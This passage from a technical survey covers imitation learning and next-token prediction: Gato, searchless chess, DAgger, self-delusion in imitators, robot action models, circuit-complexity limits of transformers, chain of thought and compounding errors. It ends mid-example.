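Decision Transformer used a separate model for each task. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They chose Gato's size, 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could control a robot in real time.

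Gato's training data was all converted into one kind of sequence. Text became tokens numbered from 0 to 31,999, and button presses became small whole numbers. Joint angles and motor forces were rounded to 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 upward. Images entered as square patches. The loss counted only text and actions, so Gato was not trained to predict its next observation.

Different tasks can look the same on screen, so Gato needs a cue to tell them apart. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another attempt at the same task. At test time, the researchers first gave Gato a successful demonstration of the task.

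Most of Gato's control data came from specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the team found it best to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's score. Gato got over half of the way from random play to the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, but the programs that produced its Atari data outperformed it. Gato therefore shows that one predictor can learn hundreds of skills, though it performs most of them less well than the specialists did.

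### Chess without search

Chess programs usually look ahead through many possible continuations before they move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a transformer could play well without looking ahead. They took the positions from 10 million online games between people and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates.

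The transformer reads a position as 77 tokens, followed by a token for one possible move, and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the model on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.

The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain this result.

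The model was much weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. In a tournament between programs, the model rated 2299 and Stockfish rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, that 412-point gap means the model would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was also 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

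The model also had help from other software. Its input was the current position with almost none of the game's history, so it couldn't detect when a repeated position was about to cause a draw, and extra code checked for this. In winning positions it sometimes switched between several good plans without finishing any of them. When it gave each of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed this, played Stockfish's choice.

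This model learned to judge moves, including bad ones, instead of only copying an expert's moves. In tests with a smaller network, the version trained on judgements solved 83.3% of puzzles, and a version trained to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the amount of data, because each position provides about 30 judgements but only one best move. An experiment with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

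### Drift

A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to copy a demonstrator can predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still fail when it takes control. Its first small mistake leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from the recordings. As in text generation, the cause is teacher forcing, which means the model was trained only on recorded sequences and not on the results of its own choices.

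Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the imitator's action differs from the expert's in a situation that the expert would reach. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

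The square arises because the imitator has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong too, for a total of up to T wrong steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the imitator never recovers. On average, it will spend about 4.9 steps in error over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

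Ross and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. They found a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck right against one, because it had no examples of getting free.

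Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first clones the expert, then lets the clone act. The expert labels every situation the clone reaches with the action the clone should have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error in situations that the imitators reach, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. When recovery is easy, u is small and the total grows in proportion to T instead of T², but when recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert who can keep labelling the clone's mistakes, which is expensive when the expert is a person.

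*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later gave a more favourable analysis of cloning, using log loss. Summed over an episode, this loss covers the entire sequence of actions, so it controls the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the episode, rather than at a typical step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that chance is roughly log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward, R, so the expected loss of reward is about R·log|Π|/n. This does not depend on the episode's length if R is fixed, and it grows in proportion to the length, rather than its square, if reward accumulates at every step.

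This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which starts from a given error per step and allows the worst case. The better result also requires that the model can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. The kart's controller was a simple weighted sum of pixel colours, so it probably couldn't represent a human driver's steering. Quadratic growth can also return if the expert acts partly at random and reward accumulates at every step. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walker and an Atari game and found, as they had predicted, that longer episodes did not make the imitator relatively worse. They still expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, for reasons that current theory captures poorly.

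### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

The Mario demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the imitator saw only features of the screen. An expert who knows more than the imitator causes another problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion.

They illustrate it with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where it is and always opens that box. The recordings therefore contain only two kinds of episode, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", in equal numbers.

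A model trained on these recordings predicts them well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because this expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. The sequence now contains "box 1", just as it would if the expert had chosen it. The model again predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, but the true probability is now ½.

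Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / P(a)

For the expert, P(a | θ) is 1 when a is the right box and 0 otherwise, so seeing the action settles the question. But the model chose without knowing θ, so its choice contains no information about θ. The repair is to treat the action as an intervention, which means setting it from outside instead of observing it. The usual notation is do(a). This removes the factor P(a | θ) and leaves the original probabilities unchanged:

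P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½

P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. It just can't learn anything from having chosen that box.

When a model makes repeated choices, the delusion can keep it from correcting a mistake. Ortega and colleagues used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by six, while the loss only divides them by three. The probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to 33%, despite the loss. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8%.

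The uncorrected imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 pulls each. In one run it pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 turns and won five times. With the correction, the imitator tried several arms in each of its three runs and then mostly pulled the best one. These runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why they differ.

The same problem arises when a user asks Decision Transformer for a high return. Suppose a gamble wins 10 points one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise, while a safe choice always earns 1. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble every time and lose 3.5 points on average. Ortega and colleagues explain that asking for a result is an action, but the model treats it as evidence that conditions are favourable.

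This kind of delusion can also happen in text. A person who writes a confident statement often knows something that the reader doesn't. If a language model generates the same statement by chance and then continues from it, the statement looks as if it was written by someone who knew. This matters less when the context includes a document that settles the question.

More recordings don't solve the problem. DAgger's advantage over cloning disappears if the clone can predict the expert exactly, but self-delusion remains even then. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model samples its own action, keeps it in its history, and receives a loss based on what the informed expert would have done at that point. This teaches it not to treat its own actions as clues. However, the method needs an expert who is available during training. A fixed recording doesn't show what would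 have happened after a different action, and another recording that begins with that action may come from a different hidden situation. In 2021 they described learning the correction from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what is hidden. (Recordings can still teach a model about causes in some cases, for example when they contain other people's experiments.)

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

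Robots face both problems, since small errors move real objects and a human operator often knows things that the cameras don't show. Most general robot models are now vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to produce robot commands. Early ones, such as Google's RT-2 and the open-source OpenVLA, predicted those commands as tokens, much as Gato did. *TOAST* (2026) explains that early models rounded each joint's command separately at every time step, while newer encodings compress a whole stretch of movement. One of these, FAST, describes the movement by its frequencies.

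According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), many newer models produce movements by diffusion, as many image generators do, or by a related method called flow matching, instead of sampling tokens. Action tokens can still help with training. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) implements two designs. One samples action tokens and carries them out, while the other uses them only to train the main network and has a flow-matching component produce the movements. In either design, the robot can learn by imitating recorded actions.

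*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained by imitation for a competition with 100 simulated chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People had recorded 200 demonstrations of each chore, about 1,950 hours in total. The model, which used FAST tokens only during training, met 39% of the goals on average. On 50 tasks from the previous year's competition, its score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, and most of the team's work had gone into longer and more efficient training. Some of the earlier weakness therefore probably came from too little training, not from a limit of imitation.

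For 14 chores, the team had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, operate the robot through software tools after a practice session. It scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the imitation model. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose those chores after Astra had done better on them in trials. OpenAI also trains its models with rewards, so the result doesn't show what prediction alone can do. Even so, a model that could practise and write code coped with chores on which the imitation model had achieved very little after 200 demonstrations of each. The public entry, which included only some of Astra's results, completed 27.3% of chores in full.

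*π∗0.6* (2025), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot model that learns first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and from human corrections, as in DAgger. A second network estimates how well an attempt is going, and the robot model learns with a label that marks whether each action was better than expected. This label resembles the returns in Decision Transformer, but it applies to a single action instead of the whole attempt.

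The company's next model, π0.7, trains on both good and bad attempts, each labelled for quality and speed. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the company's claim that this single model matches the company's reward-trained specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts 80% of the time with a type of arm for which the company had no folding data. The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is weaker. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot used an air fryer successfully 5% of the time without human guidance and 95% of the time with it. The training data contained a few related episodes, and The Decoder found that one looked very similar to the test.

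In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other businesses. Customers upload their own recordings and train the model further for each application (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Dina quotes the company's admission that "real-world robotic applications are not easy" (*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

### When recordings are enough

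Recorded behaviour can be enough to teach a model to act well over long episodes. Chess suited this approach because almost everything that matters is visible on the board, which leaves little room for self-delusion. The training positions came from millions of human games, including games with mistakes, and Stockfish had evaluated every legal move in each position. The model therefore had examples of what to do in bad positions as well as good ones. Few household robots have data like this, because their demonstrations mostly show people succeeding and nobody labels every other movement the person could have made.

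Demonstrators can record some of the missing data in advance. They can make deliberate mistakes and then recover from them, and they can say aloud what they know that the cameras don't show. A model trained on such recordings still only predicts, but it is less likely to drift or to treat its guesses as facts. Recordings are not enough when the model's mistakes lead to situations that no demonstrator encountered, or when success depends on a fact that only the demonstrator knew. The model then needs corrections from an expert, or a way to try things and learn from the results.

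## What can a transformer compute in principle?

Better data cannot help a model if no setting of its parameters gives the right answers. Researchers have therefore studied what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters. Some of their theorems make transformers look unlimited, and others make them look weak. These results are consistent because they hold different things fixed, such as the number of layers, the precision of the numbers inside the network, or the number of tokens the model can write before it answers.

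### Approximating any function

In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019), Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, to any desired accuracy. The sequences must have a fixed length, and their values must stay within a bounded range. The network also needs position encodings, which are trainable vectors added to the input to mark each item's place. Error is averaged over all inputs, so the network can still be far off on a small share of them.

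Each block of the network can be tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but the number of blocks has no limit. In the proof, the first layers round every input number to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each item a code that depends on the whole sequence, so "I" gets one code in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". The remaining layers turn each code into the desired output.

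This construction is a lookup table with an entry for every possible rounded sequence. If a sequence has n items of d numbers each, the construction needs roughly n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. For ten single numbers rounded to ten levels each, that is 100 billion layers. Yun and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because an arbitrary continuous function contains about that much to memorise. Their theorem shows that using the same parameters at every position doesn't prevent transformers from approximating such functions, but it has little bearing on what a network of realistic size can do.

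### The limit on a single pass

A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied what such a network can compute in one pass. They assumed that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most c·log n bits, where c is a constant. A number of that size can identify any position in the input, since 20 bits can distinguish a million positions, but it can't hold the whole input.

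They proved that a network of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. A circuit is an arrangement of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. TC⁰ circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow like a fixed power of the input length, but the longest path from input to output can't grow. One simple program must also produce the circuit for every input length.

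TC⁰ contains a fair amount of arithmetic, including multiplication, division and the sum of a long list of numbers. It also contains parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Its circuits are too shallow to carry out a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. A circuit of fixed depth can do all the arithmetic in a layer, including the weighted average over all positions, so a fixed number of layers also gives a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the fact that transformers process all positions at once, which also makes them efficient to train. They suspect that any equally parallel design has a similar limit.

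Tracking objects shows what the limit means. Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5, and a text lists swaps:

- Swap positions 1 and 3, which gives CBADE.
- Swap positions 3 and 5, which gives CBEDA.
- Swap positions 4 and 2, which gives CDEBA.

Ball E ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in position 1. An ordinary program keeps the current arrangement in memory and updates it after each swap. A transformer that must answer immediately has the same fixed number of layers to work with whether the list has three swaps or three million.

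Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* why a transformer may be unable to track five balls. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining a list of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ have two-input gates, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five balls through every list of swaps in one pass. With four balls or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰. The difference comes from the same algebraic property that rules out a general formula for equations of the fifth degree.

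Nobody has proved the conjecture. In fact, nobody has proved that any problem with a reasonably fast algorithm lies outside TC⁰.

The five-ball problem is also part of other tasks. Merrill and colleagues show this for following a chess game from a list of starting and ending squares. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) extends the limit to another simple task. The input is a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, and the model has to name the last point on the chain containing a given starting point. If the same conjecture holds, the model can't always do this in one pass.

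The limit applies to perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer could still succeed at any particular length. For example, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more. If a few layers can handle each round, a network with a few dozen layers could track the balls through a thousand swaps. The limit doesn't apply to the chess model of Ruoss and colleagues, because its description of a position always has 77 tokens.

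Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, rather than a number that grows with the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit for this case, which is that the network stays within AC⁰, or TC⁰ without majority gates. Parity is outside AC⁰, so a fixed-precision transformer that answers in one pass must fail at parity once strings are long enough, whether or not the conjecture is true. One difficulty is that an average over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough.

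A more recent theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, also does not depend on an unproven conjecture. It covers tasks that apply several functions in sequence, each to the result of the last. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), the theorem shows that such a task becomes exponentially harder when it needs more steps than the network has layers, and that writing intermediate steps can remove that difficulty. The proof covers transformers with a mask, the kind that predicts next tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta write in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that a similar proof for transformers without a mask would be a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

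### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought gets around the one-pass limit because the model makes a new pass for every token it writes. In the example with the balls, it can write the arrangement after each swap: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. To write the next arrangement, it needs only the current one and the next swap. Five balls have 120 arrangements and there are ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every possible step. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with one or two layers is deep enough to do this.

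Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to combine permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. With written steps, even shallow networks learned the task well. Networks trained to predict the partial results without reading them back did not solve the task, so the improvement came from reading the steps, not just from having more labels to learn from.

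"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" proves that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, even if it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Each token holds the output of one gate. To produce it, attention fetches the outputs that feed into the gate, and the small network after attention applies AND, OR or NOT. The token then enters the first layer on the next pass, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many steps the computation can take. The circuit's wiring is stored in the position encodings, and each input length can have a different network, so the theorem doesn't provide one model that works at every length.

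Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a single transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step.

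Because the transformer has no tape, the hard part is finding the symbol now under the machine's head. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. For example, after moving right, right and left, the machine is one cell to the right of its start, where it last was after its first move.

This construction needs logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the others. It also prevents a position from attending to itself and slightly generalises the usual way of rescaling vectors between layers. Under these and the earlier assumptions, the length of the chain determines what the model can solve:

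| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five balls |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

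A very short chain adds nothing because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the chain has ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, only 1,024 chains are possible. The circuit can check them in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove the second row of the table.

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The word "exactly" in the table is based on two proofs, one that the transformer can imitate any such algorithm and one that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in polynomial time. With a chain of this length, the transformer can solve systems of linear equations, but it can't solve general planning problems unless they have polynomial-time algorithms that nobody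 has found.

The last row is Turing completeness. Pérez and colleagues proved it for transformers with unlimited numerical precision, a separate encoder and unusual position encodings. Schuurmans (2023) achieved it by giving the model an external memory. Ordinary language models have neither unlimited precision nor an external memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof from 2026 that needs only logarithmic precision and uses softmax attention, as real transformers do. Even a Turing-complete model can't determine for every program whether it will stop.

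Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 study of the minimum chain lengths needed to solve several standard algorithmic problems. The bounds assume hard attention, in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring positions, so they don't automatically apply to real models.

### Learning from steps and learning from answers

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) gives conditions under which it can. His result covers even linear predictors, which have no hidden layers and score each possible next token by a weighted sum of features of the context. If the training sequences include suitable intermediate steps, such a predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently. Each step has to be simple enough for a weighted sum to compute,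 so the sequences may need many steps.

Parity shows how this works. Suppose the answer depends on some unknown subset of n input bits, and is 1 if that subset contains an odd number of 1s. The model could go through the chosen bits and keep a running answer. To update it, the model has to combine the running answer a with the next bit b, and the result should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can do this, but an extra token makes it possible:

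c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

new answer = a + b − 2c

If a and b are both 1, then c is 1 and the new answer is 0. If only one of them is 1, then c is 0 and the new answer is 1. So two easy tokens per bit are enough. The written steps also show which bits belong to the subset, because the other bits don't affect the running answer.

Gradient descent has great difficulty finding a large subset from inputs and final answers alone. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n bits, each with its own parity rule. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so knowing how well a guess matches one rule doesn't help predict how well it matches another.

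To make this precise, write each answer as +1 or −1 and let χ_S be the parity rule for subset S. For any function f with values between −1 and 1, the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs measures how well f matches that rule. Because the rules are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of these averages satisfy

Σ_S (average of f·χ_S)² ≤ 1

The sum has 2ⁿ terms, so a typical term is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. For a yes-or-no answer trained with log loss, the gradient depends on the correct rule only through averages of this kind. With 100 bits, a typical average is about 10⁻¹⁵ or smaller. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and random variation between batches of data hides the difference.

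Parity is hard to learn here because of the training method and the missing intermediate steps. The examples provide enough information, since a standard method for solving linear equations can usually identify the subset from slightly more than n of them. The architecture is also sufficient, because a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute parity in one pass. Learning is easier when the subset is known to contain only a few bits, because there are then far fewer possible subsets to distinguish.

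### Coming close to the best possible prediction

Most real sequences are partly random, so the best a model can do is give the right probabilities. In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) study how much context this takes for sources whose next item can depend on the whole past. They compare the ideal prediction from the full history with a prediction from only the last M items, and construct a transformer with M + 1 layers and one attention head per layer that closely approximates the M-item prediction.

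For some data sources, the error from forgetting older items falls quickly as the context window grows. One example is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the observations. If the next state depends on the last N states, the error from using a window of M items shrinks in proportion to α^⌊M/N⌋, where α is a number below 1 and ⌊M/N⌋ is M/N rounded down. With α = 0.5 and N = 1, a window of ten items reduces the error by a factor of about 1,000.

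This requires the source to be forgetful, so that a predictor that starts with a wrong estimate of the hidden state gradually corrects it. The five balls don't meet this requirement, because a predictor that sees only the swaps and misses the first one can get every later arrangement wrong, however many more swaps it reads. Akman and colleagues also assume that every hidden state can produce every observation, which rules out sources where a single observation reveals the hidden state.

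Their guarantee that training finds a near-optimal network comes from stochastic control, a theory of choosing actions step by step under uncertainty. They treat the network's layers as the steps and search over a finite set of parameter choices. Developers train language models with gradient descent instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover those models.

Another theorem from 2026 concerns the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, consider N independent sequences of T tokens, where each token depends only on a limited stretch of the past. They prove that

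expected gap ≤ (2B(1 + 2ρ) + log d) × √(τI / 2NT)

Here ρ is the context length, d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and B limits the size of the scores the model gives to tokens. The term I measures how much information the trained model holds about its training data, and τ measures how slowly the influence of the past on the source's output fades. If everything else stays the same, quadrupling the number of sequences halves the bound. A longer context raises the bound, because each token then affects more predictions.

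In experiments on simple children's stories, longer contexts reduced the loss on both training and new text, but more on the training text. On hourly readings from electrical equipment, contexts beyond about 24 hours did not clearly improve results on new data. The bound applies only to the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data, so it doesn't show that a model predicts well. For example, a model that gave every token the same probability would have no gap but would be useless for prediction.

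### What the theorems leave out

Every real model has a limited context window, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Turing completeness requires a chain of thought that can grow without limit, and a model that has to keep its whole chain in the window can't write one. The window also limits what the negative results imply, since a network that fails on long enough inputs may work on every input that fits.

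Attention also adds a lot of computation to long chains. A chain of a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons for each attention head in each layer, while an ordinary computer can carry out a million simple steps in a fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer will often be impractical. The theorems on what a transformer can express also don't cover how much computation it takes to find its parameters, and even training that provably takes polynomial time can take far longer than anyone has.

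Most current language models write intermediate steps, so the one-pass limit applies to each token rather than to the whole answer. When a known algorithm solves the problem, a program can generate any number of these steps for training, as Kera and colleagues did with the partial products in their polynomial multiplications. Published human work is a less complete source, because a finished proof usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. No known method can generate such steps for Lyapunov functions in general, and Alfarano and colleagues' training pairs contain none.

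## When does next-token training fail to teach the task?

Critics of next-token prediction often conflate two complaints. The first is that a model that predicts each token well can still make a mistake somewhere when generating a long answer. The second is that, on some tasks, training never teaches the model to predict a crucial token, however much data it gets. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues for separating them. A program that checks answers and asks for another try can make up for occasional mistakes, but not for a failure to learn the task.

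### Errors that add up

The best-known argument about generation comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he lets e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

By LeCun's formula, if each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), a 500-token answer has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this "without a major redesign". He again called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

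The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of error and that no later token can correct an earlier error. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet these assumptions.

Even if they do, the formula sets no fixed limit on length, because the limit depends on e. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

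H ≈ ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps.

Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose a perfect checker checks the 500-token answer every ten tokens and makes the model rewrite any block that contains an error. Each block is right about 90% of the time, so the model writes about 550 tokens. If the checker sees only finished answers, the model has to write about 150 of them, or 76,000 tokens, to get a correct one.

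Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk of error. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they expect errors on the rest to become rare as context builds up. If 45 tokens in a 500-token answer carry a 1% risk and the others carry none, the answer is right 64% of the time. But the expected number of errors is then 0.45, compared with 5 when every token carries a 1% risk. If the expected number stays at 5 and all the errors fall on those 45 tokens, the answer is right only about 0.5% of the time, so concentrating the errors doesn't help by itself. The argument holds only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

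### What long chains of thought show

Sinha and colleagues measured how error rates change during a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

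The error rate also rose as the task went on. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Making the models larger didn't help. This rise in errors resembles the drift of a cloned policy, so LeCun's formula can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

Models trained to write a chain of thought mostly did not show this effect. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out even four steps when it had to answer immediately, but R1, its reasoning version, carried out over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100. With a 1% error rate per step and no correction, a run of 2,100 steps would succeed less than once in a billion tries.

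Such long runs could come from making fewer mistakes or from correcting more of them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested correction by inserting false sums, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the chains of thought of four open models. On simple word problems, three R1 models gave the right final answer after a chain of thought that still ended in a wrong result in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on a harder set of problems.

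The models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. On the unaltered word problems, the smallest R1 model's chain of thought reached a wrong result 17.5% of the time, and the final answer was still right in only about a ninth of those cases. This count excludes mistakes the model fixed before its chain of thought ended. A false sum inserted by someone else is probably easier for a model to notice than an error it was inclined to make. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four small open models, which solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers located the error for them.

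Next-token training also doesn't easily teach models to recover from their own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on artificial errors didn't teach models to correct their own, even when the examples covered the plausible mistakes. Reinforcement learning has become the main method for teaching self-correction.

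*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable for a contract, in which every clause has to be right, but it describes a chain of thought poorly, because a model can write a wrong estimate, revise it, and still give a correct answer.

LeCun's formula therefore doesn't set a general limit on models that write one token at a time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By May 2026, its estimates for the best model had passed 16 hours. Work of that length takes far more than 500 tokens. However, reward training and tools that report errors contribute to such results, so the results don't show that prediction alone teaches a model to recover from errors.

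### A first step that training never teaches

LeCun's argument takes for granted that the model has learned to predict each token fairly well. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which this doesn't happen. The model sees a network of numbered points with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. A small example has two arms:

17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 5

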